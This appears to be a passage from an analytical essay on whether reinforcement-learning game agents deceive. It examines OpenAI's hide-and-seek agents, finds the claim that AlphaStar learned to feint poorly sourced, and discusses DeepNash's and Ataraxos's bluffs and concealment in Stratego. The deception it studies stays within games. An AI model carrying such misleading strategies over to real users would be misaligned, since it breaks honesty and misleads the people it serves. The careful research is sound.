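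Running out of view is the only strategy that relies mainly on the seekers not knowing something. Chisholm and Feehan would count it as deception because it keeps a seeker from forming a true belief. Under definitions that require a false belief, such as Mahon's and Carson's, very little in any of the six stages would count as deception.

These stages also depend on the design of the game. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and had one hider play one seeker, the agents went through only two stages. The hider ran away and used a box as a movable shield. This is an even clearer case of hiding without secrecy, because the seeker can see the box moving and the hider is obviously behind it.

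### Locking a box or lying about it

Developmental psychologists have a test that distinguishes stopping a rival from fooling one. In a 1992 experiment, Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared autistic children with other children. Each child had to keep a treat in a box safe from a puppet thief but let a friendly puppet have it. In one condition, the child could lock the box when the thief came. In the other, the child could not lock it but could tell the thief that it was locked. The friendly puppet served as a control, because a child who locked the box against both puppets, or told both that it was locked, had not singled out the thief.

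The autistic children were much better at locking the thief out than at lying to it. Both acts protect the same treat from the same thief, so a child who uses the lock properly knows whom to stop and wants to. If the same child can't lie to the thief, a likely explanation is that the child doesn't see that the thief will act on what it believes. The child could also have trouble with speech or with holding back the true answer, both of which lying requires.

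*Out of sight or out of mind*, a related study of autistic children, links the difficulty with lying more directly to beliefs. Children's ability to deceive correlated highly with their performance on a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong about the facts. The study also looked at the kinds of mistakes children made in a hiding game. The autistic children enjoyed keeping an object out of sight but didn't treat the game as one of keeping information from the other player. Children without autism did treat it that way, including those with learning disabilities whose mental age was no higher than the autistic children's.

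If a child closes one hand over a coin and leaves the other open and empty, the coin is out of sight, but everybody knows where it is. Similarly, a closed fort in the middle of an open play area keeps the hiders inside out of sight, but it doesn't conceal where they are.

OpenAI's hiders have learned the equivalent of locking the box. The equivalent of the lie would be to make the seekers think that a loose ramp was locked, perhaps by dragging it to the edge, where ramps are normally locked, without locking it. This can't work for long if the trained agents receive the facts about locks that the code provides. A seeker then learns whether a ramp is locked as soon as the ramp is in view, and the hiders can't change what it observes or talk to it. The hiders therefore had very little chance to try deception, so we can't conclude from their success with locks that they would be unable to deceive.

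The comparison with children is also limited because the hiders' success with locking is much weaker evidence that they understand their opponents' goal. A child in Sodian and Frith's experiment chooses the lock after a short explanation of who the thief is and what it wants, which is some evidence that the child understands the thief's goal. The hiders took over a hundred million games to start locking ramps, and the learning rule required only that locking tended to come before a higher reward.

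### A fort with nobody in it

Hiders can use boxes to deceive seekers without speech. For example, they could build a closed fort in one room, lock it, then stand behind a wall in another room. The seekers would find the fort, conclude that the hiders are inside, and spend the rest of the game trying to get in. This decoy works only if the seekers draw that false conclusion, so a seeker with a complete map would ignore it.

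A decoy, which is an empty closed fort, can look exactly like an occupied one from outside. In the example with four rooms, finding a closed fort raised the probability that the hiders were in the first room from 25 to 94 per cent. A seeker that reasons this way about a decoy would reach a false conclusion, although the same reasoning would be correct for an occupied fort. The decoy would therefore be active deception on any account that defines deception by its effects, and on the stricter accounts too if the hiders intended to fool the seekers.

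The hiders often have enough boxes to build a decoy, since a fort takes two or three and some games have nine. But Baker and colleagues report nothing resembling a decoy.

The closest thing to deception in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments is a closed ring of boxes with the seekers inside. In one variant, the seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost points whenever they did. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. When the researchers removed a penalty for standing near the outer wall, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. We can't learn much about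 hiding from this variant because its reward didn't depend on being seen. The hiders clearly obstructed the seekers, who could hardly have been mistaken about what was happening to them.

The researchers might have missed an occasional decoy. They tracked training partly by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and these measures would not distinguish an empty fort from an occupied one. They also examined individual games, but they could not have watched all of the hundreds of millions played. If decoys had been a regular strategy, though, someone would probably have noticed hiders standing outside their own fort.

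It isn't surprising that the hiders didn't learn to build decoys, because hiding inside a fort usually works better. For simplicity, suppose the hiders are either out of view or in view for the whole game. If a fort keeps the seekers out in 95 games out of 100, the hiders' average reward per step is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A decoy would do better only if it fooled the seekers in more than 95 games out of 100 while the hiders stood in the open behind a wall.

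A decoy would help the hiders more when the seekers know how to get into a fort, as they do in the ramp and box-surfing stages. If forts fail half the time, the average reward for sitting in one is zero, while a decoy that fools the seekers in 70 games out of 100 would earn an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But the hiders found a physical defence in both stages. They learned to defend against ramps in only about 10 million games, and once they had locked the ramps, forts worked again and a decoy would have gained them little.

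Decoys would also become less effective the more often hiders built them. Suppose that when the hiders were elsewhere, the first room contained a closed fort three times in ten instead of one time in fifty. Finding a fort there would then raise the probability that the hiders were inside it to only 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.225), or one half. A seeker that had learned this might search the other rooms first, and a seeker that had faced the right way during the preparation phase might have seen the hiders leave.

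The reward also discourages decoys. In many team games, one player can show themselves to draw opponents away from the others. Here, the whole team gets −1 at every step at which a seeker can see even one hider. A hider that ran past a seeker to lead it away from the fort would immediately lose points for its team, and at best the team would return to the +1 it was already getting. This rules out most feints that a single hider could make with its own body.

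### Remembering what is out of sight

A seeker that had seen the hiders leave a decoy would benefit only if it remembered this. Baker and colleagues tested the agents' memory for hidden objects in a task called object counting. They fixed an agent in place and had it watch six boxes, each of which moved left or right at random until it disappeared behind a wall. Well after the last box had disappeared, they checked whether the agent's memory still contained the number that had gone each way.

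The agent couldn't answer the question itself, because it could only move, grab and lock. The researchers therefore froze its policy and trained a small extra network to read the answer, a number from 0 to 6, from the agent's memory. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" would be right about 31 per cent of the time. The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with a network with random parameters, and with agents that had never played hide-and-seek but had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar arrangements of the same kinds of objects.

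The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. More strangely, their performance depended on when in training the researchers tested them. Agents from the first stage, which had only learned to run and chase, did extremely well, much better than all the comparison networks. Agents from the later stages had lost this ability.

Agents improved with every stage at another task, in which they had to find a hidden box, lock it and return to where they had started, so the decline wasn't a general loss of memory. Those from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first. One possible explanation for the decline is that agents in the first stage benefit from keeping track of things that have just gone behind a wall. Once the hiders lock most objects in place, an object that is out of sight is likely to be where it was, so there is less to keep track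 of. Baker and colleagues themselves suspect that object counting depends on something that isn't closely related to skills like navigation and tool use.

The weak result could also mean that the later agents still had the information, but in a form that the small network couldn't read. Remembering how six boxes divided also differs from remembering which way one hider went. Still, the result gives us little reason to suppose that the late-stage seekers keep a detailed record of what has gone out of view, so we can't assume one when we explain how the hiders' moves affect them.

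The other three tests involved using objects. In two of them, locking four boxes in an unknown order and moving boxes onto marked sites, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster than the comparison agents and did slightly better in the end. In the third, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually did as well as a network that started from scratch but took slightly longer to get there.

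This result is odd for agents that had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI concludes that the agents can build precisely in hide-and-seek but can't readily use the skill elsewhere. To make a decoy, the hiders would also have to build an empty shelter rather than one around themselves, which may be further from their abilities than it seems.

None of the five tests measured whether a hider keeps track of what the seekers can see. *Visual Hide-and-Seek* (2019), a study of different agents in a different game, suggests that an agent can learn to predict whether it is visible. This ability would also be useful to OpenAI's hiders, since their reward depends on whether they are seen. But to build a decoy on purpose, a hider would have to predict what a seeker will conclude when it sees a closed fort and no hiders. An agent can be very good at staying out of view without predicting what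 a seeker will conclude.

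## Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

In StarCraft II, a defender who waits until an attack is certain will usually respond too late, so an agent has far more opportunity to mislead an opponent than in hide-and-seek. There is little evidence that AlphaStar learned to feint, although researchers who write about deception in AI often cite it as an example.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim that AlphaStar learned to feint comes from a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, which shares its main title, *AI Deception*, with the 2025 survey. The 2023 survey states that AlphaStar's game data show it has learned to "effectively feint" by sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. It adds that such abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players. Under the survey's definition, an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or goals,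 so it is odd that the survey describes the feint in terms of what AlphaStar intended.

Park and colleagues cite a Vox article for the feint, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The article covers a January 2019 demonstration in which DeepMind showed recordings of AlphaStar beating two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. MaNa then won a single live game. The statement about "game data" is therefore based on a news report, not a published analysis of the games.

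The 99.8 per cent figure comes from the paper that Vinyals and colleagues published in October 2019, which calls the agent in the earlier matches a "different, preliminary version". That earlier agent could act faster, didn't have to move a camera around the map, and played only one of StarCraft's three races (the Protoss) on one map. An article from January is therefore not evidence of how the October agents played, let alone that feints helped them win.

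The October AlphaStar agents were rated above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, but this does not mean they defeated 99.8 per cent of them. A rating is an estimate based on a limited number of results and the opponents' ratings. The final agents played 90 games, 30 with each race, and won 61 of them, as the science journalist Garisto (2019) reported.

DeepMind's own accounts of AlphaStar don't mention a feint. *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the January results, describes how strategies changed during training. Early agents favoured risky rushes with a few strong units or gun emplacements. Later ones built more workers than usual, or sacrificed two Oracles (flying units that are good at killing workers) to disrupt the opponent's economy. The October paper covers training and results in great detail but doesn't mention feints or bluffs.

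The 2025 survey *AI Deception* nevertheless makes the claim more strongly, saying that AlphaStar manipulated the fog of war to show "false troop positions" while concealing its real attacks. It cites the announcement and the October paper, but neither says this. The fog only hides things, so a player can't use it to display an army somewhere else. A player can show troops that don't exist by using a Protoss unit called the Sentry, which creates hallucinations of other units. AlphaStar's observations include whether a unit is a hallucination when a human player would know. But neither cited source reports that AlphaStar used hallucinations to mislead anyone.

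Commentary by players and researchers doesn't settle whether AlphaStar learned to feint. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who had followed professional StarCraft, thought that none of AlphaStar's strategies were entirely new and that it stood out for its control of fast units called Stalkers (Irpan, 2019). In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO later described the early agents' style as "a little bit degenerate". They often favoured one type of unit and won with a single, perfectly executed attack. That style doesn't seem to have relied on elaborate diversions.

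Vanessa Volz, an AI researcher, suggested in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* that AlphaStar might be surprising the professionals more than out-thinking them. Players can make mistakes against an unfamiliar style even when no move is misleading. MaNa had no practice games against AlphaStar, so he had little idea what it usually did.

So there is no good published evidence that AlphaStar feinted, however often people repeat the claim. It may still have done so, since most commentators were interested in whether its speed was fair and could easily have let a feint pass without comment.

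### What AlphaStar copied from people

Even if AlphaStar feinted convincingly, it might have learned to do so from human players, because its training began with human games and continued to use them in later stages.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to predict a human player's next action at each point in recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players. They then trained it further on 16,000 wins by players with ratings above 6,200, which is close to TLO's own. If such players march towards a base and withdraw in five out of every hundred similar positions, a network that predicts them well will do so about as often, and it can do this without representing their purpose. Without any reinforcement learning, this network had a higher rating than 84 per cent of ranked players.

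Reinforcement learning then changed the network according to whether it won (+1), drew (0) or lost (−1). Throughout this stage, the agents also received a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the network that imitated people. They could therefore keep a human habit that didn't lose them games, but a new habit had to help them win often enough to outweigh the penalty.

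DeepMind also tested how much the human data mattered, using a smaller training setup with one race and one map. The full method reached a rating of 1,540 on an internal scale, and imitation alone reached 936. An agent that learned without human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the "Very Easy" opponent that comes with the game. Feints are unlikely to matter much at that level. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, AlphaStar could hardly learn its game without human examples.

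After imitation, the agents trained in what DeepMind calls a league, which contained current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The October league had three types of agent. The main agents were the ones that DeepMind later tested against people. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, with a preference for those they found hard to beat. The chance of choosing a past opponent was proportional to

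(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and p is a positive number that sets how strong the preference is. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times out of ten gets 0.01. The agent therefore meets the harder opponent 25 times as often.

The other two types were meant to find weaknesses. "Main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind reset every main exploiter to the imitation network whenever a copy of it joined the league, and reset the league exploiters a quarter of the time, so the search for new tricks kept restarting from human play. Almost 900 players joined the league over 44 days.

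Such a league could plausibly reward a feint. Suppose that an attack by a whole army wins 40 per cent of games. If a detachment marches elsewhere first, the weaker main attack wins 35 per cent of games when the defenders stay where they are and 65 per cent when they follow the detachment. If they follow it with probability q, the feint wins

0.35(1 − q) + 0.65q = 0.35 + 0.3q

of the time, which is more than 0.40 whenever q is above one sixth. An exploiter that faced a main agent with a habit of chasing armies would gain from feinting, so feints would become more frequent. But the main agent would then lose to this exploiter, meet it more often and learn to stay at home. Once it followed the detachment less than one time in six, the feint would cost games.

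League training could have strengthened a feint that AlphaStar copied from people, produced a new one, or removed one that no longer worked. DeepMind found millions of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the October league's players, nearly all involving exploiters, so tricks that beat only some opponents were probably common. But we would need to compare an agent's play before and after the league to know whether those tricks included feints.

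The January agents trained similarly, first by imitation and then for 14 days in an earlier league. After losing to them, MaNa told DeepMind that he had not expected "a very human style of gameplay". If the agents did feint, imitation would be the simplest explanation.

### Moves that look like a feint

Feints are also hard to recognise on screen. A group of units that crosses the map, stops near a base and turns back could be doing several things. The best way to tell them apart is to ask what the move would gain if the opponent ignored it.

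| Move | If the opponent ignores it | If the opponent sends troops to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Feint | Gains little or nothing | The real attack elsewhere meets fewer defenders |
| Harassment | Kills workers or buildings | Does less damage, but keeps the troops busy |
| Scouting | Shows what the opponent has | Shows how the opponent responds |
| Attack that is called off | Goes ahead | Turns back to avoid a bad fight |
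| Attack on two fronts | Does damage in both places | Still does damage wherever the defence is weaker |

Going by DeepMind's description, the sacrifice of the two Oracles was harassment, which works by obstruction and doesn't require the opponent to believe anything false. Oracles kill workers, and a player with fewer workers collects resources more slowly and has to spend some of them on replacements. This hurts the opponent even if they know exactly what the Oracles are doing and that no other attack is coming. "Sacrifice" here means only that AlphaStar gave up two units for something worth more.

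DeepMind mentions no second attack alongside the Oracles' flight, so there is no reason to read it as a feint. It could have been one if the Oracles had approached the workers to draw the defenders back, then left before doing much damage, while AlphaStar's main army was already on its way to a different base. The disruption to the economy would then have been a minor part of the gain.

Irpan describes AlphaStar attacking MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers at once, each of which repeatedly struck and withdrew. Each group on its own looked much like a feint, but all three were doing real damage, and MaNa would have suffered more by ignoring any of them. This attack on several fronts worked because AlphaStar could control all three groups precisely.

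Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, explains in *Oriol Vinyals*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, that a player who scouts may give away information they were hiding. An opponent who sees a scout in the north can infer that the player is interested in the north. A player could exploit this by scouting a place they don't plan to attack, but players ordinarily scout to gather information, and any false conclusion the opponent draws from that is accidental.

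An attack that a player calls off is the most difficult case, because it can look identical to a feint from the opponent's side. The two differ in what would have happened if the defenders had stayed away. A player may also send an army forward without having decided between them, planning to attack if the base is empty and leave if it isn't, and gain something either way.

Feints are harder to identify in AlphaStar's play because it produces no statement of its plans. Its memory might contain something like a plan, but we can't tell that from watching it retreat. To say that AlphaStar had "no intention" of attacking, we would need to know that it would have turned back even from an undefended base.

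The word "distraction", which Park and colleagues use, is also ambiguous, because a player can send troops somewhere to use up an opponent's attention without misleading them about anything. Human players can look at only a small part of the map at a time, so two simultaneous attacks can overwhelm a defender who understands both and has no false beliefs about them. AlphaStar's October version had a limited camera too, and TLO, who advised DeepMind on its fairness, noted that it didn't always catch everything when he did several things at once.

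### The game that MaNa won

In the live game, the human player, MaNa, seemed to lead AlphaStar's army around the map. He faced a new agent that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera as people do. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a match report on a StarCraft site, credits his win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals, heavy units that are strong against Stalkers.

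Before he attacked with that army, MaNa loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them inside AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar's Stalkers came back, he picked the Immortals up and flew off, then returned once the Stalkers had left. One commenter on the match report thought AlphaStar had been winning, with a better income and a larger army, until it "got stuck really bad" on these drops. The same commenter noticed that AlphaStar never split its Stalkers to trap the transport and was indecisive when the main attack came.

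Viewers in a thread started by the writer gwern were also puzzled by the army's behaviour. One recalled the broadcast's commentators asking where AlphaStar's units were while MaNa attacked its base. Gwern thought MaNa had seen a group of them go past without doing anything.

By the test in the table, MaNa's drops were harassment rather than a feint, because the Immortals would have destroyed a good deal if AlphaStar had ignored them. The drops also kept AlphaStar's army at home while MaNa built up his own, which was probably worth more to him than any damage they did. He may well have intended both effects. After his earlier defeats, he had told DeepMind that his play relied on "forcing mistakes" and exploiting human reactions.

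AlphaStar's mistake doesn't look like a false belief either. The Immortals in its base were real and dangerous. AlphaStar identified the threat correctly but chose the wrong response, when it should have left a few units behind to shoot at the transport and used the rest elsewhere. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* likewise attributes the loss to AlphaStar's failure to manage its units sensibly.

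Several commenters suggested that the agent hadn't encountered this kind of harassment in training, which would also explain why the trick kept working. A person who runs back to base three times for the same transport will probably try something else the fourth time, but AlphaStar's parameters don't change during a game, so it can only change its response in ways it learned in training. If no opponent in the league had punished it for bringing the whole army back, training would not have taught it a better response.

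In the January game, therefore, the player manipulated an agent's behaviour without clearly deceiving it. Someone who looked only at the movements of the two armies might think the agent had been fooled, because its army ran back and forth. Similarly, when AlphaStar's human opponents move their troops to the wrong place, that alone doesn't show that AlphaStar deceived them.

### What the replays could settle

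DeepMind released recordings of all 11 games from January and of every game the later agents played online. A StarCraft replay can show the whole map or only what one player could see. So a researcher could look for possible feints, in which AlphaStar sends a group towards a base, the opponent sees it and moves troops, the group leaves without fighting, and a larger attack starts somewhere else.

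No one has yet published even one such game, but a single example would be weak evidence of feinting. Across hundreds of games with many marches in each, some retreats will come just before an attack elsewhere by chance. Stronger evidence would be that AlphaStar's groups nearly always turned back at a certain kind of base, even when nobody came to defend it, and that its main army attacked elsewhere soon afterwards. If the groups attacked whenever the base was undefended, the marches that turned back were probably real attacks that AlphaStar called off when it met resistance.

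The online replays could also help show whether AlphaStar copied feints from people or discovered them in training. Vinyals and colleagues tested a network trained only to imitate people. It played 90 online games, 30 for each race, the same number as the final agents. If the final agents feinted much more often than this network, that would be some evidence that the league encouraged feints. If the rates were similar, AlphaStar probably learned to feint from people and kept doing it.

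Even if the final agents feinted more often than the imitation network, the difference could be due to chance or to their opponents. Suppose a researcher found feints in 9 of the imitation network's 90 games and 18 of the final agents' 90. A gap of that size would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the true rates were equal. The online system also matches players of similar strength, so the two versions met different opponents. Stronger opponents may scout more, which would give a feint more chance to work. The 971,000 human games would at least show how often people at each level make the same kind of move.

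The replays can't show what an opponent believed, since a player who moves troops may only be taking a precaution. MaNa and TLO could have told an interviewer what they expected at a given moment, preferably soon after the game. AlphaStar's online opponents were mostly strangers who didn't know they were playing a program.

A replay also cannot show what AlphaStar would have done if a particular defender had stayed in their base. Testing that would require recreating the position, changing the defender's response and running the same trained network again. DeepMind published replays, pseudocode and details of the network's architecture, but the paper does not list the trained parameters among the available materials.

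## Which self-play agents both hide information and bluff?

No published game shows AlphaStar feinting, but DeepMind has published positions in which a later program, DeepNash, hides its strength and others in which it seems to bluff. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players can see where each other's pieces are but not what they are. Deception is easier to judge in Stratego than in StarCraft because the game record shows what every hidden piece was, and so whether the opponent guessed correctly.

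### What a Stratego piece gives away

In Stratego, each player starts with 40 pieces and secretly arranges them on the four rows nearest to them. Most pieces have a rank, and the highest is the 10, or Marshal. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece's square. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both pieces leave. The Spy is the weakest piece, but it can capture the 10 by attacking it. A Bomb beats any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the enemy with no legal move.

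A battle therefore identifies a piece completely, while a move reveals less. Seven of the 40 pieces (the Bombs and the Flag) can't move, and only one piece is a 10, so the chance that an arbitrary piece is the 10 rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 33 when it moves. Most pieces move one square at a time, but a Scout (rank 2) can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line. Moving more than one square reveals that a piece is a Scout, but a Scout that takes only single steps looks like any other movable piece.

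Players also infer what a piece is from its behaviour. A piece that chases a known 8 can probably beat it, and one that runs from a 6 is probably weaker than a 6. The rules guarantee neither, so a player can exploit both expectations. Leaving a 10 among other unmoved pieces conceals where it is. Chasing an 8 with a Scout gives the opponent false evidence that the Scout can beat it. This is a bluff, an action that makes a hidden asset look stronger or weaker than it is.

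### How DeepNash learned

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash by self-play from scratch, without human games. Unlike AlphaStar, which might have copied a feint from people, DeepNash can't have copied any bluffing from them. It is also "model-free", which here means that it doesn't explicitly try to infer the opponent's hidden pieces. Its network maps its observations directly to the probability of each move.

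The training aims at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in such games, as AlphaStar's league did. To prevent this, Perolat and colleagues change the reward. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player receives

r − η log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′₀(b))

where r is the ordinary reward, π and π′ are the two players' current policies, π₀ and π′₀ are fixed reference policies, and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose η is 0.2 and a player has become twice as likely to make some move as its reference policy was. It then pays 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, whenever it makes that move, compared with 1 for winning the game. The opponent receives whatever the player pays. These payments slow the two policies down until they settle. The settled policies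 become the new references, and the process repeats, moving closer to an equilibrium each time.

The formula doesn't reward moves for hiding a piece or misleading the opponent. But a policy near equilibrium has to be hard to read, because an opponent could exploit any fixed link between a piece's identity and its behavior. DeepNash varies its starting positions and chooses at random between moves that seem about equally good, according to DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022). This is a form of concealment, since it makes the opponent's guesses less reliable without pointing them towards a particular mistake.

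People did shape DeepNash's behaviour in two other ways. The network's input includes a description of what the opponent can know about DeepNash's pieces, so the network didn't have to work out which of them were still unidentified. In matches, a hand-written rule curbs what Perolat and colleagues call "inconsistent bluffing", so human opponents saw only the learned bluffs that the rule allowed.

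### Strong pieces that stay unidentified

In one game against a person, DeepNash lost a 7 and an 8, among other pieces, while its opponent kept every piece ranked 7 or above. In return, DeepNash identified the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s. The opponent had not identified any of DeepNash's remaining pieces, and only two of them had moved. Although DeepNash was well behind in material, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

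The opponent could also work out from these battles, by elimination, that DeepNash's 10 and 9 were still on the board, but they had little idea where. Almost any unmoved piece could have been the 10, a Bomb or the Flag. DeepNash did nothing that pointed the opponent to the wrong piece, so this is concealment and not deception, except under definitions as broad as Chisholm and Feehan's.

But concealment was only part of what DeepNash gained. Finding the opponent's 10 would have been useful even if all of DeepNash's own pieces had been face up. The 70 per cent estimate doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the opponent's pieces from the benefit of hiding DeepNash's.

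A second position is clearer evidence of hiding. DeepNash's unidentified 9 could have captured a 6, but its policy split all its probability among three other moves. Perolat and colleagues think it probably valued keeping the 9's identity secret more than capturing the 6. This is plausible because an opponent who knows which piece is the 9 can safely attack it with a 10.

Declining to attack also gives the opponent something to misread, since a piece that leaves a 6 alone looks as though it can't beat one. Suppose the opponent thinks that the piece is equally likely to be stronger or weaker than the 6, that stronger pieces take a 6 seven times out of ten, and that weaker ones never try. After seeing the piece decline, the opponent's credence that it is the stronger kind falls from 50 per cent to

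0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23

DeepNash declined to capture the 6 with its 9, perhaps only to keep the 9's identity hidden. The same move would also serve as a bluff of weakness, because an opponent who inferred that the piece was weak would be wrong. Ellin counts withholding as deception only if it leads someone to a false conclusion, and the board position doesn't show what the opponent concluded.

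### Pieces that act out of rank

In its best-known bluff, DeepNash began chasing an opponent's piece that it had already identified as an 8, using a Scout that the opponent had not yet identified. DeepNash had lost its only 9, so only its 10 could capture the 8 and survive. The opponent therefore had good reason to suspect that the chasing piece was the 10.

The opponent led the pursuer towards their Spy, which attacked it. The pursuer was a Scout, which outranks the Spy, so the Spy was captured. DeepNash had risked a minor piece and removed the only enemy piece that could have captured its real 10 by attacking it.

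The chase passes the test for a feint, which AlphaStar's moves didn't clearly pass. If the opponent had ignored the Scout, it could only have stopped or attacked the 8 and lost. The chase gains something only if the opponent mistakes the Scout for a stronger piece, and an opponent who could see all the pieces would not have run. The locked ramp, by contrast, stops the seekers whatever they know.

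The Spy's attack is also better evidence about the opponent's beliefs than a StarCraft player's troop movements. A Spy loses to nearly every piece that can move, so there is little reason to attack with it unless the target might well be a 10. But a player can attack without believing that the target is a 10. If capturing the 10 is worth three times as much as keeping the Spy, the attack is worthwhile once the chance of a 10 exceeds 25 per cent. The announcement describes the opponent once as deciding that the pursuer was "most likely" the 10 and once as "convinced" that it was. The attack is consistent with either description, and also with a player who merely thought the gamble worth taking.

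The weaker reading is enough for deception on the graded view. Even with only a dozen unidentified pieces left, a randomly chosen one would have less than a one in ten chance of being the 10. The chase therefore presumably made the opponent much more confident that the chasing piece was the 10, and they lost their Spy as a result.

In another position, DeepNash seems to bluff in the other direction, passing off a strong piece as a weak one. It moved its unidentified 10, and the opponent attacked with a known 8, which it lost. Perolat and colleagues call this a negative bluff. In their interpretation, the opponent took the 10 for a lower-ranked piece, possibly the Spy, that DeepNash was using to feign strength.

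If that is right, the case resembles the joke about Pinsk and Minsk. DeepNash moved the 10 more or less as a player would normally move a 10, and the opponent erred by suspecting a trick. This is harder to call deception, because the way the piece moved suggested its true rank. DeepNash benefited from the general reputation of bluffing players, and we would need to see it choose such moves more often against suspicious opponents before concluding that it exploits suspicion. It can't do that deliberately from one game to the next, because its policy is fixed and it doesn't remember earlier opponents.

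In the last position, DeepNash brought an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's 10, where a player would normally send a Spy. The 10 can safely attack a Spy but can't safely stop beside one, so an opponent who suspects a Spy has to be careful where they move the 10. A few moves later, DeepNash captured a 5 that could have taken the Scout and shown that it wasn't the Spy. The bluff and the concealment depended on each other, since approaching the 10 suggested a Spy and capturing the 5 kept the opponent from finding out otherwise. This fits Bell and Whaley's claim that nobody can show the false without hiding the real.

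These positions show that one network, trained on one reward, both held back a 9 and sent a Scout after an 8. Concealment and bluffing can be distinguished by whether the move gave the opponent a cue and whether that cue was misleading, though the declined capture is a borderline case.

These examples don't establish how often DeepNash hides information or bluffs. Perolat and colleagues picked the positions as illustrations, and how misleading a chase is depends on how often the chasing piece really is strong, as with bets in poker. The researchers also inferred the opponents' beliefs from the play. One of them, Vincent de Boer, is a former world champion, so the inference is informed, but they report no interviews with the anonymous players. They say they use the words "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience.

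### Ataraxos

DeepNash is no longer the best Stratego program, and it was weaker than its early results suggested. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in 2022, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026) that most strong players had left the site by then. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked people who played it. Some of its bluffs may therefore have worked only because its opponents were weak. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer runs, so this is hard to check.

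The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost less than $8,000 and used 163 million games of self-play and no human games. DeepNash trained on 5.5 billion games of self-play.

Niemeijer played the 20 games over three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for habits and exploit them. If Ataraxos had depended on tricks that work only once, he should have started to see through them. The games are therefore some evidence that its secrecy and bluffs work against an experienced opponent, though it may have won mainly by playing well in other ways, since players also praised its defence and endgames.

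Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has a separate belief network for predicting hidden pieces. It also has a network that arranges the pieces at the start and a move network that proposes moves. After training those two, Sokota and colleagues had them play more games against themselves and trained the belief network on the positions. The belief network receives what one player can see and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Every prediction can be corrected during training because the game program records what the pieces really are. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, because if one piece is the 10, no other can be.

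During a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to look ahead. When it has 20 legal moves, it draws about 50 possible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces. It tries each move in each arrangement, lets the move network play both sides for another 39 moves, and averages the estimated values of the resulting positions. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

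Ataraxos's search can find a profitable bluff without working out what the opponent believes. Suppose it considers chasing an 8 with a Scout. In the simulated games, the move network also plays the opponent, which sees the Scout as an unidentified piece. If the simulated opponent retreats as it would from a 10, the chase scores well. The belief network doesn't model the opponent's beliefs about Ataraxos's pieces either, since it predicts only what the opponent's pieces are.

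The program's input contains the closest thing to such opinions. The preprint *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) lists several hundred facts that the networks receive about a position. For each of Ataraxos's own pieces, these include the probability, from the opponent's point of view, that it is a Scout, a 10 and so on, assuming that all moves so far were random. A real opponent doesn't assume this, so the probabilities reflect what an opponent could infer from the rules but not from Ataraxos's behaviour.

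Other inputs cover behaviour by recording whether a piece has ever threatened a known 8, run from a known 6, or passed up a chance to attack an adjacent enemy piece, as DeepNash's 9 did. The designers thus specified which kinds of behaviour might be revealing, for both players' pieces, and Ataraxos learned by itself how to interpret them.

Sokota and colleagues also tested how much the belief network's learned guesses help. Search with those guesses was rated 2218, search with guesses that assume random play was rated 2148, and the move network without search was rated 2095. A 70-point lead corresponds to scoring about 60 per cent in a match, although the margins of error of the first two ratings overlap slightly. The learned guesses presumably help because players' habits reveal more than the rules alone do. The same network might also be used to measure how much a given move reveals.

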